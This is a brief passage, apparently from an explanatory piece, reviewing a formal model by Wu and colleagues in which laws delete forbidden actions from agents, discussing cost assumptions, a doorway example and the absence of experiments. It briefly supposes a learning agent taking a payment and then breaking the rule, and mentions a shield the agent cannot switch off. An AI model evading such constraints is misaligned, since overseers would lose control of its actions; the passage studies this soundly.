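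The model assumes that every forbidden action costs an agent the same amount. At the doorway, though, an agent that may not enter loses its reward, while one that may not wait might lose nothing. Wu and colleagues leave more general costs to later work. They support the method with proofs and examples, not with experiments on learning agents. In their model, a law deletes the forbidden actions, so an agent cannot take the payment and then break the rule. With real learning agents, preventing this would require a mask or shield that the agent cannot switch off.
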